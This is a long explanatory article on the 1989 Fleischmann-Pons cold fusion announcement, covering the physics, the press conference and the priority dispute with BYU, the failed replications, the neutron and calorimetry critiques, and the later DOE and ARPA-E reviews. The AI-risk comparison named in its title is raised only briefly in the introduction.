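# Cold fusion, the norm against extraordinary claims made outside peer review, and distrust of AI risk arguments

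## What was announced in Utah in 1989, and how

Cold fusion is the claimed fusion of hydrogen nuclei inside a metal at or near room temperature. On 23 March 1989, two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah, told a press conference in Salt Lake City that they had achieved it in a glass vessel about the size of an iced-tea glass. Laboratories in many countries tried to repeat the work, but most failed, and by the end of the year most scientists had rejected the claim. Scientists have since treated the episode as a warning against announcing a result before peer review, in which independent specialists assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it.

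The warning may also apply to arguments about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a global disaster, up to human extinction. Much of that argument has reached scientists through forums, blogs and preprints, which are papers made public before peer review or without it. Whether the comparison is fair depends a good deal on what happened in Utah, and the usual retelling leaves out some of it.

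### Why fusion needs heat

Atomic nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other, and the repulsion grows as they get closer. The nuclear force, a much stronger attraction, can bind two nuclei into one, but it reaches only about a millionth of a billionth of a metre. The electrical repulsion that nuclei must get past to come within that range is called the Coulomb barrier. Quantum mechanics occasionally allows a nucleus to pass through this barrier without the energy to overcome it, an effect called tunnelling. Jones, Palmer and colleagues (1989) explain in *Observation of Cold Nuclear Fusion in Condensed Matter* that tunnelling sets the rate of fusion in cold hydrogen. The chance of tunnelling falls extremely fast with distance. In an ordinary hydrogen molecule, the nuclei are tens of thousands of times too far apart, and the fusion rate is practically zero.

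Stars, hydrogen bombs and experimental reactors overcome the barrier with heat, because hot nuclei move fast enough to get close when they collide. Fleischmann told Congress that reactor builders aim for temperatures of 100 million to 1,000 million degrees, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Recent Developments in Fusion Energy Research* (1989). Physicists also knew one way to fuse nuclei at room temperature. A muon, a short-lived particle like an electron but some 200 times heavier, can draw two hydrogen nuclei close enough to fuse. Nobody had found a way to get useful energy from this. It did mean that room-temperature fusion was not an absurd idea, though no one had shown that a piece of metal could bring it about.

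The fuel in Utah was deuterium, hydrogen whose nucleus holds a neutron as well as a proton; heavy water is water made with it. When two deuterium nuclei fuse they nearly always follow one of two paths, in roughly equal numbers:

- deuterium + deuterium → tritium (1.01 MeV) + a proton (3.02 MeV)
- deuterium + deuterium → helium-3 (0.82 MeV) + a neutron (2.45 MeV)

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen with two neutrons. An MeV, or a million electron volts, is a unit of energy suited to single nuclei. A third path, to ordinary helium and a gamma ray, occurs less than once in a million fusions. Neutrons also produce gamma rays when hydrogen in the surrounding water captures them.

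These energies make it possible to check a claim of fusion heat by looking for neutrons. One watt of heat takes more than a trillion fusions each second, and about half of them emit a neutron. Charles Barnes, a nuclear physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), gave the figure as 10¹² neutrons per second per watt in *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an account in Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science. A table-top cell that made a few watts by fusion would give everyone near it a dangerous dose of radiation.

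### The cell and the two claims

The apparatus was an electrolytic cell, a vessel in which an electric current splits water. The negative electrode was a palladium rod, and the positive electrode was a platinum wire wound around it. Both sat in heavy water containing a little dissolved lithium deuteroxide to carry the current. At the palladium surface, the current freed deuterium atoms from the water. Some paired up and bubbled off as gas. Others entered the palladium, which readily absorbs hydrogen, then lost their electrons and moved through the metal as bare nuclei.

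Fleischmann and Pons thought this crowding might be enough for fusion. They calculated from the voltage that compressing deuterium gas to an equivalent state would take more than 10²⁶ atmospheres, though Pons told Congress that no such pressure exists inside the metal. The comparison describes the energy of the dissolved nuclei and does not show that they come any closer together, as fusion requires.

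The first claim in *Electrochemically induced nuclear fusion of deuterium* (Fleischmann and Pons, 1989) was of excess heat, meaning more heat leaving the cell than the electrical input and known chemistry can account for. The claim rests entirely on calorimetry, the measurement of heat. Any such cell warms up, because only part of the electrical energy goes into splitting the water. The two chemists subtracted the 1.54 volts used for splitting from the cell voltage, multiplied the remainder by the current, and treated the result as the heat the current should produce. This works if the deuterium and oxygen leave the cell without recombining inside it. They said they had confirmed this from the amount of heavy water they had to add.

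Fleischmann and Pons reported excess heat from palladium rods one, two and four millimetres thick, and said it grew with the current and with the volume of the metal. The heat peaked at more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium, and it continued for more than 120 hours. Fleischmann told Congress that the total was about a hundred times what any conceivable chemical reaction in the cell could release.

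The gain looks more modest as a share of all the electricity supplied. By Fleischmann and Pons's own figures, the excess heat was between 5 and 53 percent of that energy. Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail* reported the claim as heat at four times the input power, and a ratio that large seems to rest on a projection to a more efficient cell that would recycle its own gas. Fleischmann called that cell hypothetical when he showed Congress the numbers. The projection for one rod was 1,224 percent in the paper's first printing, and a published correction reduced it to 308 percent. The largest wattage in the paper, 26.8, was also calculated, by scaling up a measurement from a rod 1.25 centimetres long to a length of 10 centimetres.

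The second claim concerned nuclear products. A detector near one cell counted neutrons at three times the background rate, from which Fleischmann and Pons calculated that the rod emitted about 40,000 a second. They also reported gamma rays from the water bath and a slow build-up of tritium. These results would have been remarkable if correct, but they could not explain the heat. The same rod was supposedly giving 1.75 watts of excess heat, which by Barnes's rule would require well over a trillion neutrons a second. Pons put the general mismatch at a factor of a billion. He and Fleischmann recognised the gap and concluded that most of the energy must come from an undiscovered nuclear process. A sceptic could take the same gap as evidence that the heat measurement was wrong.

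One other event influenced Fleischmann and Pons. During a run with a one-centimetre cube of palladium, part of the metal melted, part vaporised, and the cell and some of the fume cupboard around it were wrecked. Krivit (2006), in slides that draw on the paper, press reports and books, also describes a hole through the bench and a crater in the concrete floor. Fleischmann and Pons thought nuclear ignition was a plausible explanation and printed a warning in their table of results. But deuterium and oxygen can also explode chemically, and nobody had instruments running that could have determined the cause.

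### The quarrel with Brigham Young University

Pons and Fleischmann conceived the experiment in 1984 and spent about $100,000 of their own money on it, using university rooms and power. Fleischmann later said the chance of success was so low that it had seemed almost wrong to ask anyone for money. By August 1988 they wanted to do more than they could pay for, so they applied to the US Department of Energy for funding. One of the reviewers was Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, not far south of Salt Lake City.

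Jones was an obvious but awkward choice. The department had funded his work on muon-catalysed fusion since 1982, and his group had also looked for fusion in metals. The main sources for what followed are two partisan accounts. Jones and two BYU colleagues wrote one in the spring of 1989, which Kowalski (2004) later posted in *Jones's manuscript on history of cold fusion at BYU*. The other, *Timeline of the Early Conflict Between Steven Earl Jones and Martin Fleischmann/Stanley Pons* (Krivit, 2015), is by a journalist hostile to Jones and relies heavily on a book by Gary Taubes.

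People at Utah accused Jones of taking ideas from the proposal. In response, BYU pointed to a page of Jones's notes, stamped by a notary on 7 April 1986, that listed palladium among the metals to try, and to a May 1986 record by his colleague Paul Palmer of building an electrolytic cell and filling it with heavy water. Krivit replies that the work had lapsed for most of two years, and that Jones's logbook has nothing on the subject between a group meeting on 24 August 1988 and 20 September, the day Jones recorded the Utah proposal. A week later, a BYU student had instructions to start electrolysis.

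Both sets of dates can be true. They are strong evidence against wholesale theft, since Krivit's own timeline includes the 1986 cell. But reading the proposal may have revived a dormant project, and according to Taubes, Jones did not deny that it might have given him some impetus.

Jones recommended funding the proposal and suggested that the groups work together. Collaboration made some sense because BYU had a good neutron detector and the Utah chemists were measuring heat. Pons and Fleischmann visited the BYU laboratory on 23 February 1989 and learned there that Jones was ready to publish. He had already submitted an abstract for a talk at the American Physical Society's meeting in May.

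On 6 March the presidents of both universities met with the scientists. Utah's president, Chase Peterson, spoke about the money the invention could make. In BYU's account, Jones held up a small flashlight and said he would be extremely surprised if the process could power even that in the foreseeable future. Jones thought he had found a faint emission of neutrons, of interest to geologists, while Peterson was thinking about an energy source. The Utah side wanted up to eighteen more months before anyone published, but Jones would not wait.

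The meeting ended in a compromise. According to both BYU and Krivit, the two groups agreed to submit papers at the same time, on 24 March. BYU adds that everyone promised to say nothing in public until then, and that Pons confirmed the date by telephone on 21 March without mentioning that he and Fleischmann had already sent a paper to another journal. Jones cancelled a departmental talk and a student's conference paper to keep the agreement. BYU learned of the press conference from the Department of Energy on 22 March.

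### The press conference and the paper

Accounts of why the university did not wait one more day cite patents and competition with Jones for credit. Axios' *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago* (2024), citing the sociologist Bart Simon, reports that administrators staged the event to protect patent claims the university had made earlier in March. In Taubes's account, Peterson feared that a talk by Jones would count as public disclosure and let others exploit the discovery without paying. According to Krivit's publication, New Energy Times (2016), the conflict with Jones forced the announcement. Jones reported that when he met Fleischmann in Italy some weeks later, Fleischmann conceded that the press conference had been unfair to BYU and said that administrators had pressed him into it. Jones is the only source for that last claim, though it is consistent with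 the two chemists' wish to keep the work quiet for eighteen months.

Fleischmann had given the story to the *Financial Times* a day early because of a British holiday, and a Japanese-language radio station had repeated it by the morning of 23 March, before the press conference began. There, Pons announced a "sustained nuclear fusion reaction by means which are considerably simpler than conventional techniques", as quoted in KSL's *25 years ago a dream caught fire — and died* (2014). The university's press release quoted Fleischmann as expecting the discovery to be relatively easy to turn into a usable technology for heat and power. According to a catalogue of the video recordings at Archives West, officials discussed patents, Peterson read out a letter from the governor, and a guide showed reporters round the laboratory. When someone asked whether anyone else was doing such work, James Brophy,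 the university's vice president for research, replied, "We're not aware of any such experiments going on." By BYU's account, Brophy had complained about Jones to a BYU professor thirteen days earlier.

Jones's group faxed its own paper to *Nature* that afternoon. The next day, a Utah representative went to Salt Lake City airport for the joint submission. The press attended, but no one from BYU came.

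Fleischmann and Pons submitted their paper to a journal before they announced their result on 23 March, although it is often said that they went to the newspapers instead. Robert Roe, who chaired the congressional hearing on 26 April, opened it by wrongly saying that the announcement had come before submission. The *Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry* received the manuscript on 13 March and a revised version on 22 March, and Krivit's slides give 22 March as the day Fleischmann and Pons learned that it had been accepted. Pons defended himself by telling the committee that chemists may announce a result once a journal has accepted the paper, whereas physicists send drafts to their colleagues first. The defence is partly fair, but the review had taken nine days at most, and on 23 March only a small circle of people could read the accepted paper.

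The paper was an eight-page preliminary note, with full experimental details to be published elsewhere. Its corrections fill most of two further pages, a sign of haste. They add the name of a third author, Marvin Hawkins, whom the first printing had left out, and reduce the scale on the gamma-ray graph from 25,000 counts to 1,000.

Fleischmann and Pons sent a second manuscript to *Nature* and withdrew it after the reviewers asked for more information. *Nature* said that they had not answered the reviewers. Fleischmann told Congress that they had, in a document of about nineteen pages, and that they withdrew the manuscript because the work now needed a full-length paper of a kind *Nature* does not print. *Nature* published Jones's paper in April.

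### What other laboratories could find out

The way the announcement was made drew suspicion at once. Robert Sachs, a former director of the Argonne National Laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the press conference "makes you suspicious". Many scientists tried the experiment anyway, but their first difficulty was not knowing what it involved.

Caltech's attempt is the best documented. On 24 March two young chemists there, Reginald Penner and Michael Sailor, started work from a newspaper story that mentioned palladium, heavy water and electricity. It did not name the substance dissolved in the water, so they guessed perchloric acid, which was wrong. On Monday they heard by phone, fax and BITNET, a computer network linking universities, that the solution contained lithium. They guessed lithium perchlorate, which was also wrong. On Wednesday they learned that the solution was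 alkaline. They did not have the right ingredient until a much-faxed preprint reached their group leader, Nathan Lewis, some time between 29 March and 1 April. They also learned then that larger electrodes were supposed to work better, while theirs were wires a quarter of a millimetre thick. By then palladium was so scarce that Sailor drove to Long Beach for an eighteen-inch rod, and its price rose while he was on the way.

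The preprint did not explain how to prepare the palladium, so a graduate student, Pat Santangelo, still had to infer a method from Fleischmann's older papers on separating hydrogen from deuterium. On 19 April a rumour spread that the palladium had to be cast. The group borrowed a geologist's furnace that night and failed twice before casting a usable piece. They later learned that Pons and Fleischmann had used ordinary extruded wire.

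This also made the claim harder to test. While the recipe remained uncertain, a failure counted for little, because the experimenters might always have got some further detail wrong. Fleischmann used that argument before Congress. He said the note held enough for a "cool and collected" reader to repeat the work, but admitted that it lacked experimental details and added that people could telephone or fax to ask for them. He also said he had seen other groups' equipment and that it could never have detected the heat.

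News of the announcement spread faster than the details. Within two hours of the start of the press conference, Chapman (1989), in *Room Temperature fusion*, summarised that morning's newspaper reports for several science groups on Usenet, a network of electronic discussion boards. On 31 March, Horne (1989), in *Cold Fusion preprint from Fleischmann and Pons*, told physicists on the same network that copies of the paper were circulating. Douglas Morrison, a physicist at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, ran an email newsletter. He summarised results from around the world at the American Physical Society's meeting in early May. According to the society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989), he said that findings were mostly negative in Western Europe, but that many were positive in Eastern Europe, Italy and Asia.

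Bruce Lewenstein, who studies science communication at Cornell University, discussed the affair in *Cold Fusion and Hot History* (1992) and *From Fax to Facts* (1995). He argues from cold fusion that scientists communicate with each other through many media at once, and that these media interact. In the usual model, researchers establish a fact among themselves before journalists translate it for everyone else. Events at Caltech support his argument, because researchers there used a newspaper article as a laboratory protocol for several days. He also regards the publicity, politics and patent disputes as ordinary parts of modern science that were more intense in this case. The problem in late March was that scientists had little reliable detail to share. If Lewenstein is right, their use of informal channels did not set cold fusion apart.

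### Public money before confirmation

The university sought federal money before the test results were in. On 7 April the Utah legislature voted $5 million for cold fusion, including $500,000 for patent lawyers, and the university asked Congress for another $25 million. Peterson told the House committee that the country might have to build the upper floors of engineering and commerce while the scientific basement was still under construction.

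His consultant, Ira Magaziner, argued for early investment as a bet. He said he had no idea whether the science was real. If it was not, early investment would waste at most a few million dollars; if it was and America delayed, Japan or Europe would take an industry worth billions. This reasoning is sound in form and does not require anyone to believe the claim, but Magaziner gave no estimate of how likely the claim was to be true. Without one, the same argument would support spending a few million dollars on almost any idea with a large enough potential payoff. James Scheuer, a congressman from New York, complained at the same hearing that the wish to protect future profits seemed to have driven events more than normal peer review had.

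The state's money went into a National Cold Fusion Institute, which opened in the university's research park in August 1989, when most laboratories had given up. Its first director, Hugo Rossi, resigned in November. He later said he could not get the staff to collaborate and that Pons had repeatedly refused to share data. In 1990 Peterson announced a $500,000 gift from an anonymous donor, then had to admit that the donor was the university. Faculty members demanded an audit and a scientific review. The institute closed at the end of June 1991 with its funds spent and the effect unconfirmed. The university kept paying lawyers to pursue the patents for some time afterwards, but none of the applications succeeded.

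## What the failed replications showed, and what later tests have added

Fleischmann and Pons published figures for both the heat from a palladium rod and the number of neutrons it emitted. Known physics links the two, so physicists could test the claim before anyone else had built a cell. The neutron figures damaged the claim more than all the laboratories that looked for heat and found none. This evidence against the claim also holds even if hardly anyone outside Utah ever repeated the experiment properly, as some later complained.

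### The missing neutrons

Charles Barnes's rule that deuterium fusion emits a trillion neutrons a second for each watt is a round figure. The two common deuterium fusion reactions release 3.65 MeV on average, and one watt is about 6.24 trillion MeV per second. One watt therefore takes about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, and half of them, about 850 billion, emit a neutron.

Fleischmann and Pons reported 1.75 watts of excess heat and 40,000 neutrons a second from a rod four millimetres thick and ten centimetres long, at a current of 64 milliamperes per square centimetre. Fusion producing that much heat should have released about 1.5 trillion neutrons a second, about 40 million times as many as they reported. The factor of a billion that Pons quoted fits the highest heat figures in the paper better than it fits this rod. Fusion releasing only 40,000 neutrons a second would produce about 50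 billionths of a watt, far too little to warm the cell measurably.

A panel advising the US Department of Energy examined possible ways around this problem in the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989). Even if every fusion took the tritium path, which emits no neutron, each tritium nucleus would fly off with about 1 MeV of energy. A few in every hundred thousand would then fuse with nearby deuterium, and that reaction does emit a neutron. The panel estimated that this would produce about 100 million neutrons a second for each watt, still thousands of times the Utah figure.

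According to Physics Today, chemists at Utah proposed instead that the deuterium was fusing by the rare path that produces ordinary helium, and that the metal absorbed the energy that normally leaves as a gamma ray. To explain the lack of neutrons, this path would have to be more than ten trillion times as common as in other experiments. The panel knew of no way for the metal to cause this, because the outcome depends on events at a scale about 10,000 times smaller than an atom. Any transfer of energy to the metal would also have to give off some high-energy radiation. Helium would build up at about 260 billion atoms a second per watt, enough to detect easily. By November 1989 several laboratories had examined used electrodes, and none had reported helium. In a June summary for the Energy Research Advisory Board (1989), Sandia National Laboratories listed helium analyses that included material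 from Texas A&M University, where two groups had reported excess heat. None of those analyses found helium.

It was also hard to see why fusion would happen in palladium at all. Deuterium nuclei in palladium stay at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice their distance in a molecule of deuterium gas. By the panel's figures, even in the gas, a mass of deuterium equal to the Sun's would undergo about one fusion a year. For the Utah claim to be true, the rate would have to be 40 to 50 powers of ten higher, and the fusions would have to leave almost none of their usual products.

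None of this proves that the heat was an error, since Fleischmann and Pons could still attribute it to their unknown nuclear process. But it meant that their neutrons and tritium, even if real, were no evidence for the heat, which left only the heat measurements themselves.

### How the heat balance works, and how it can go wrong

The Utah cell was a vacuum flask standing in a water bath at constant temperature. Such a flask leaks heat slowly, and the leak grows with the difference in temperature between the cell and the bath. The experimenter first runs a small electric heater in the cell to find out how many watts correspond to each degree. During electrolysis, the temperature difference then gives the heat output. In an open cell, where the gases escape, the energy spent on splitting the water leaves with them, so the sum is:

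excess heat = measured heat − (cell voltage − 1.54 volts) × current

The full energy balance for the four-millimetre rod can be calculated from the published percentages. The electrical input was about 3.9 watts, of which about 1.2 watts went into splitting the water, leaving 2.7 watts of expected heat. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 4.4 watts of heat.

If deuterium and oxygen recombine inside the cell, some of the energy assigned to the gas comes back as heat, and the formula counts it as excess. For this rod, even complete recombination would supply only 1.2 of the 1.75 watts. In seven of the paper's nine runs with rods, though, the reported excess was smaller than the energy assigned to the gas, or about equal to it. Fleischmann and Pons had to add heavy water, which is evidence against recombination on that scale, since gas that turned back into water would not have needed replacing.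 A closed cell is designed to recombine all the gas, which removes this uncertainty because the heat out should then equal the electricity in. The panel noted that most experimenters who used closed cells with strict recombination had found no excess.

Uneven temperature is harder to rule out. If the thermometer sits in a warm spot, the formula treats that spot's temperature as the whole cell's and overstates the heat produced. Fleischmann and Pons relied mostly on rising bubbles to stir the liquid. Nathan Lewis's group at Caltech built a copy of their cell with openings for several thermometers and found that the temperature varied from place to place, even when the gas bubbled vigorously. Walter Meyerhof of Stanford reached the same conclusion from a mathematical model of a cell.

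On visits to laboratories, the panel's members also found calibrations that drifted over time or were not linear as the temperature rose. Such errors matter a great deal for the argument that the Utah heat was too large to be chemical. Fleischmann and Pons reached their total of more than four million joules per cubic centimetre of palladium by adding up a power reading over five days or more. A constant error in that reading would add up too, making a chemical source seem less possible the longer the run lasted.

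The usual protection against such errors is a control, a second cell that differs only in the ingredient under test. Ordinary "light" water contains almost no deuterium, so the same apparent excess heat in a light-water cell would point to a fault in the method. The panel listed no controls for the Utah heat measurements, and their absence was one of the main criticisms made by John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, in April 1989. A light-water control is imperfect because the two kinds of water have slightly different chemical and thermal properties, but it would have caught the larger mistakes.

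The highest percentages also depended on the assumption that an improved cell would run at 0.5 volts, but Lewis thought the realistic voltage was about six times higher.

### What the laboratories found

The panel collected the heat measurements that groups had published or submitted by the autumn of 1989. Five groups had found excess heat and thirteen had not. The table lists all the positive reports and some of the negative ones. "Platinum" means a control cell that used platinum instead of palladium.

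| Laboratory | Test | Controls | Excess heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Utah | 9 cells | none | 5–111% |
| Texas A&M (Appleby) | open cells | light water, platinum | 6–30% |
| Stanford (Huggins) | open cells | light water | 10–30% |
| Texas A&M (Bockris) | 10 cells, 3 positive | platinum | 5–25% |
| Minnesota (Oriani) | 3 cells, 2 positive | light water | 2–21% |
| Caltech (Lewis) | 5 cells | light water | none |
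| MIT (Wrighton) | over 200 hours | light water | none |
| Harwell (Williams) | 11 cells, up to 33 days | light water, platinum | none |
| EG&G Idaho (Longhurst) | more than 20 cells | light water | none |
| AT&T Bell Labs (Fleming) | open and closed cells, up to 40 days | light water, platinum | none |
| Chalk River, Canada (McCracken) | 2 closed cells, 18 and 47 days | none listed | none |

Utah's percentages are calculated relative to the expected heat, which makes the excess look larger than it would as a percentage of all the electricity supplied, the usual basis.

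Caltech measured heat and also used some of the best radiation detectors available. Nuclear astrophysicists there had a neutron counter 100,000 times more sensitive than Utah's, according to Engineering & Science. Once the chemists had the right solution, they ran a cell with the same amount of palladium and the same electrode geometry as in Utah for more than 450 hours, alternately counting neutrons and gamma rays. They also ran identical cells in a calorimeter. A copy of the Utah cell followed in the last week of April. Gordon Miskelly, a postdoctoral researcher, designed it from newspaper photographs, using Pons's finger for scale, while colleagues studied television footage to see where the thermometers were.

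The group also learned how easily false positives arise. One cell seemed to run hot because the battery in a temperature sensor was dying, and a faulty connector produced what looked like a burst of neutrons. *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989), published in *Nature* by Lewis's group, reported finding no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium with a variety of metal treatments and solutions.

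Harwell, the British atomic energy laboratory, varied the metal more than most laboratories did. David Williams and his colleagues tested palladium rods, castings, beads and ribbons, using most of the range of currents used in Utah. They found no heat and no nuclear products. Sandia ran Utah-type cells for up to 45 days and got the same result, though it reported "unexpected" false positives in its summary, including false signals of both single neutrons and neutron bursts.

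Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues at MIT looked for heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium and helium, and detected none within their estimated accuracy (*Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates*, 1989). They worked at the Plasma Fusion Center, which studied hot fusion, so they too had an interest in the outcome. Their more lasting contribution was a critique of Utah's gamma-ray evidence, whose validity does not depend on anyone's motives.

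Fleischmann and Pons had published a peak in their gamma-ray spectrum as proof of neutrons, whose capture in water produces gamma rays of 2.22 MeV. (The first printing of their paper gave 2.5 MeV, which they later corrected.) Richard Petrasso and colleagues at MIT put a known neutron source in water and recorded the spectrum it produced. The Utah peak was narrower than a detector of that type can produce, and its energy scale was inconsistent. A genuine spectrum would also have contained peaks from natural background radiation, which anyone could use to check the scale. After several exchanges in print, the panel concluded that the Utah signal was an artefact of the apparatus. At a meeting of the Electrochemical Society in Los Angeles in May, Fleischmann and Pons said they no longer had confidence in these gamma-ray measurements, but they stood by their heat measurements.

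The most direct test took place in Pons's own laboratory, where a team from the University of Utah set up detectors. Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues (1990) reported the team's findings in *Limits on the emission of neutrons, γ-rays, electrons and protons*. The panel took the main results from an early version of the paper. In 67 hours with several cells running, the team saw no neutrons above background and could exclude more than one a second from any cell, a rate that corresponds to about a trillionth of a watt of fusion power. In 831.5 hours, or about five weeks, they saw no gamma rays from fusion. *Cold confusion* (1989), a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gives the same upper limit on fusion power, based on other neutron measurements.

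Pons's defenders could answer that the cells happened to be producing no heat while the detectors were on. That would make the result a weaker test of the heat, but it would not support the claim of 40,000 neutrons a second.

### Confirmations that did not last

Several groups announced positive results in April that they later withdrew or could not confirm. A team at Georgia Tech reported neutrons but withdrew the claim when it found that its detector gave false readings as the temperature changed. At Frascati in Italy, Francesco Scaramuzzi's group reported bursts of neutrons from titanium shavings in deuterium gas, without any electrolysis. Before the panel finished its report, a physicist at Frascati told its members that nobody there had been able to confirm the bursts. In 1990 a researcher at Texas A&M who had found tritium in his cells traced it to contamination of the palladium.

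A group at Los Alamos also saw neutron bursts from metal in deuterium gas, in about 30 percent of its samples. Researchers at Sandia could not reproduce them. A joint team from Yale, Brookhaven and Brigham Young University then copied the Los Alamos conditions and added counters for cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the atmosphere. In 103 hours the team saw no burst larger than five neutrons, and each small burst coincided with a cosmic-ray event. Much of the early evidence for neutrons was similarly close to the background level, where a humid or vibrating counter can produce a signal, and it shrank as detectors improved.

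The heat reports from Texas A&M, Stanford and Minnesota differed in that their authors had not withdrawn them when the panel reported. These reports are the main reason the panel did not declare the matter closed.

### Baltimore and the government panel

Physicists' opinion turned against cold fusion on 1 May 1989, at a special session of the American Physical Society in Baltimore. Steven Koonin, a theorist at Caltech, explained why the claimed fusion rates made no sense and ended with a remark about "incompetence and perhaps delusion". Lewis followed with the negative measurements and a list of errors that could look like excess heat. About half the audience then left, although two or three hours of talks remained.

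Lewis's group had planned to wait for a peer-reviewed paper before going public. It changed its mind after a House committee seemed receptive to the University of Utah's request for $25 million at a hearing on 26 April. The group's rebuttal, the most influential one of cold fusion, reached the newspapers about three weeks before *Nature* received the manuscript on 23 May. The group did present its data on screen to an audience of specialists, which Fleischmann and Pons had not done on 23 March.

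The Department of Energy's panel, which worked until November, visited several laboratories, including some that had reported heat, but its members never saw a cell that was claimed to be producing excess heat at the time. When groups with positive results sent complete cells or materials to other laboratories, the recipients mostly failed to find the effect. The panel concluded that the evidence for useful energy was not convincing and the evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive". It recommended against any special programme or research centre.

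The report is less dismissive than its reputation suggests. The panel admitted that it could not explain some sudden bursts of heat, which were too large to be explained by calibration errors alone, and it favoured modest support for well-designed experiments. The panel wrote in the preamble that nobody could yet call all the claims either proved or disproved. According to *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), Norman Ramsey, a Nobel laureate and co-chairman of the panel, threatened to resign unless his colleagues included this passage. The other co-chairman, John Huizenga, later complained that it had weakened the report.

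The panel was not neutral either. Its members included Koonin and Mark Wrighton, who co-authored MIT's negative results. This is a fair reason to read the panel's judgements with care, but it does not affect the neutron calculation, which anyone can redo.

Some outsiders took the reports of heat more seriously. In October 1989 the two chairmen of a workshop sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the electricity industry said that error could not explain the effects. One of them, John Appleby, was among the Texas A&M researchers who had reported heat. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*, four American and Canadian scientists who reviewed the Utah experiments found evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it.

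### Did anyone replicate the experiment?

In his preamble, Ramsey had also warned that if even the supporters of an effect cannot produce it at will, they can dismiss every failure as a cell that did not work for unknown reasons. Messinger and colleagues argue, conversely, that most of the failures in 1989 were not replications. They define a replication as requiring a complete protocol, the same materials, methods and measuring systems, and no changes except deliberate ones. Almost nobody could meet these conditions between March and October 1989, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published how they prepared the palladium, loaded it or calibrated the cell. Critics nevertheless took the failures as evidence against the effect.

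As history, this is largely right, and both Caltech's weeks of guesswork and later evidence support it. The US Naval Weapons Center, which the panel had listed among the failures, later reported excess heat in five of six cells with a thicker palladium rod. Messinger and colleagues also cite Peter Hagelstein of MIT, who recalls Fleischmann and Pons saying in 1989 that only 10 to 20 percent of their electrodes produced heat. MIT tested a single electrode, so at those rates it had at least an 80 percent chance of finding nothing even if the effect were real.

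The same reasoning counts against the effect when the negative tests are combined. Six of the groups on the panel's list reported how many cells they used, about 50 in total. If one electrode in ten worked, the chance that all 50 would fail is about half of one percent. If one in five worked, it is about one in 70,000. Supporters must therefore argue that something was wrong with nearly all of these cells, not just that the effect is rare. Fleischmann and Pons's paper also mentioned no such failure rate and reported heat from every rod.

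The panel compared the cells that produced heat with those that did not and found no clear difference in metal, heavy water or current, so it is hard to identify what might have been wrong. Some groups reported heat within hours at low currents, while others found none over weeks at higher currents. In 1993 Scaramuzzi told colleagues in Rome about results from American and Japanese groups which suggested that heat appears only above about 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. This proposal was useful because others could test it, and many of the 1989 groups may well have fallen short of that ratio. However, Sandia had packed deuterium into palladium by other means, up to ratios of 0.9 and 1.6, and had seen no charged particles from fusion.

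Under a strict definition of replication, the successes don't count either. Texas A&M and Stanford had no more detailed instructions than Caltech, so if Caltech's result isn't evidence about the Utah cell, neither are theirs. Michael McKubre, a leading researcher in the field, wrote in 2008 that he knew of only one exact replication, by a French group under Lonchampt in 1996. One favourable replication in nearly twenty years is very little for an effect of this importance. Lonchampt's group reported excess heat of up to 5 percent below 70°C, about 10 percent between 70°C and boiling point, and up to 150 percent at boiling. The heat balance is hardest to trust at boiling, because the cell loses most of its heat as steam, and any liquid that escapes as spray looks like extra heat if the experimenter counts it as steam.

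The argument about protocols is weakest against the strongest evidence. The neutron shortfall is clear from Fleischmann and Pons's own numbers, without repeating the experiment. Salamon's team measured Pons's cells in his laboratory, so they didn't need a protocol to follow. Messinger and colleagues accept that the two chemists blundered over the gamma rays. Their argument does help defend a narrower claim, that some palladium cells give off unexplained heat. The failed replications of 1989 make that claim unlikely but do not rule it out.

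The three authors openly disclose their stake in the question. Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team with US government funding for research in this field, and both received support from the Anthropocene Institute. Price, a philosopher of science, has followed the subject since 2011. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022), he describes betting a physicist friend a dinner that Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor, would turn out to have something genuine. In 2015 Price thought fraud and large errors were less and less likely to explain Rossi's results. More than ten years later, Messinger and colleagues acknowledge that no group has released a working reactor.

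### From the second review to the present

The Department of Energy reviewed the subject again in 2004, at the request of researchers in the field. According to ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), reviewers met the proposers in August and the department published its conclusions in December. The eighteen reviewers divided about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. On the more important question of whether there was evidence of nuclear reactions, a third were at least somewhat convinced. Many reviewers complained that the effect was still not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade of work. The department said that calorimeters had improved a good deal but that the conclusions were much the same as in 1989. The reviewers again favoured funding individual, well-designed proposals, but researchers in the field said that the funding never came.

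In 2015, Google began funding a larger effort, with some 30 researchers working on about a dozen projects. The programme stayed confidential until 2019, when Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues described it in *Nature*. They had found no evidence of cold fusion, but they said the conditions in which it is supposed to occur are very hard to create, so the rejection of 1989 may have been premature.

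Messinger and colleagues object that these teams did not replicate anything either, because the original protocols still do not exist in enough detail. This is true, and in 1989 it was a reason to give the claim more time. But after thirty years, with ample money and sympathetic scientists, supporters still have not produced a protocol that works for other researchers, and that is itself evidence against the effect.

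In 2023, ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, announced about $10 million for eight projects to try to break the deadlock. Its staff wanted a "reference experiment" that any competent laboratory could run on demand and that would convince outsiders. They gave priority to detecting neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles over heat, and also paid for specialist teams at the University of Michigan and Texas Tech University to help with the measurements. This was sensible given the first thirty years of research, because apparent excess heat could always come from an error in the energy balance, while a clear nuclear signal in several laboratories would be difficult to explain away.

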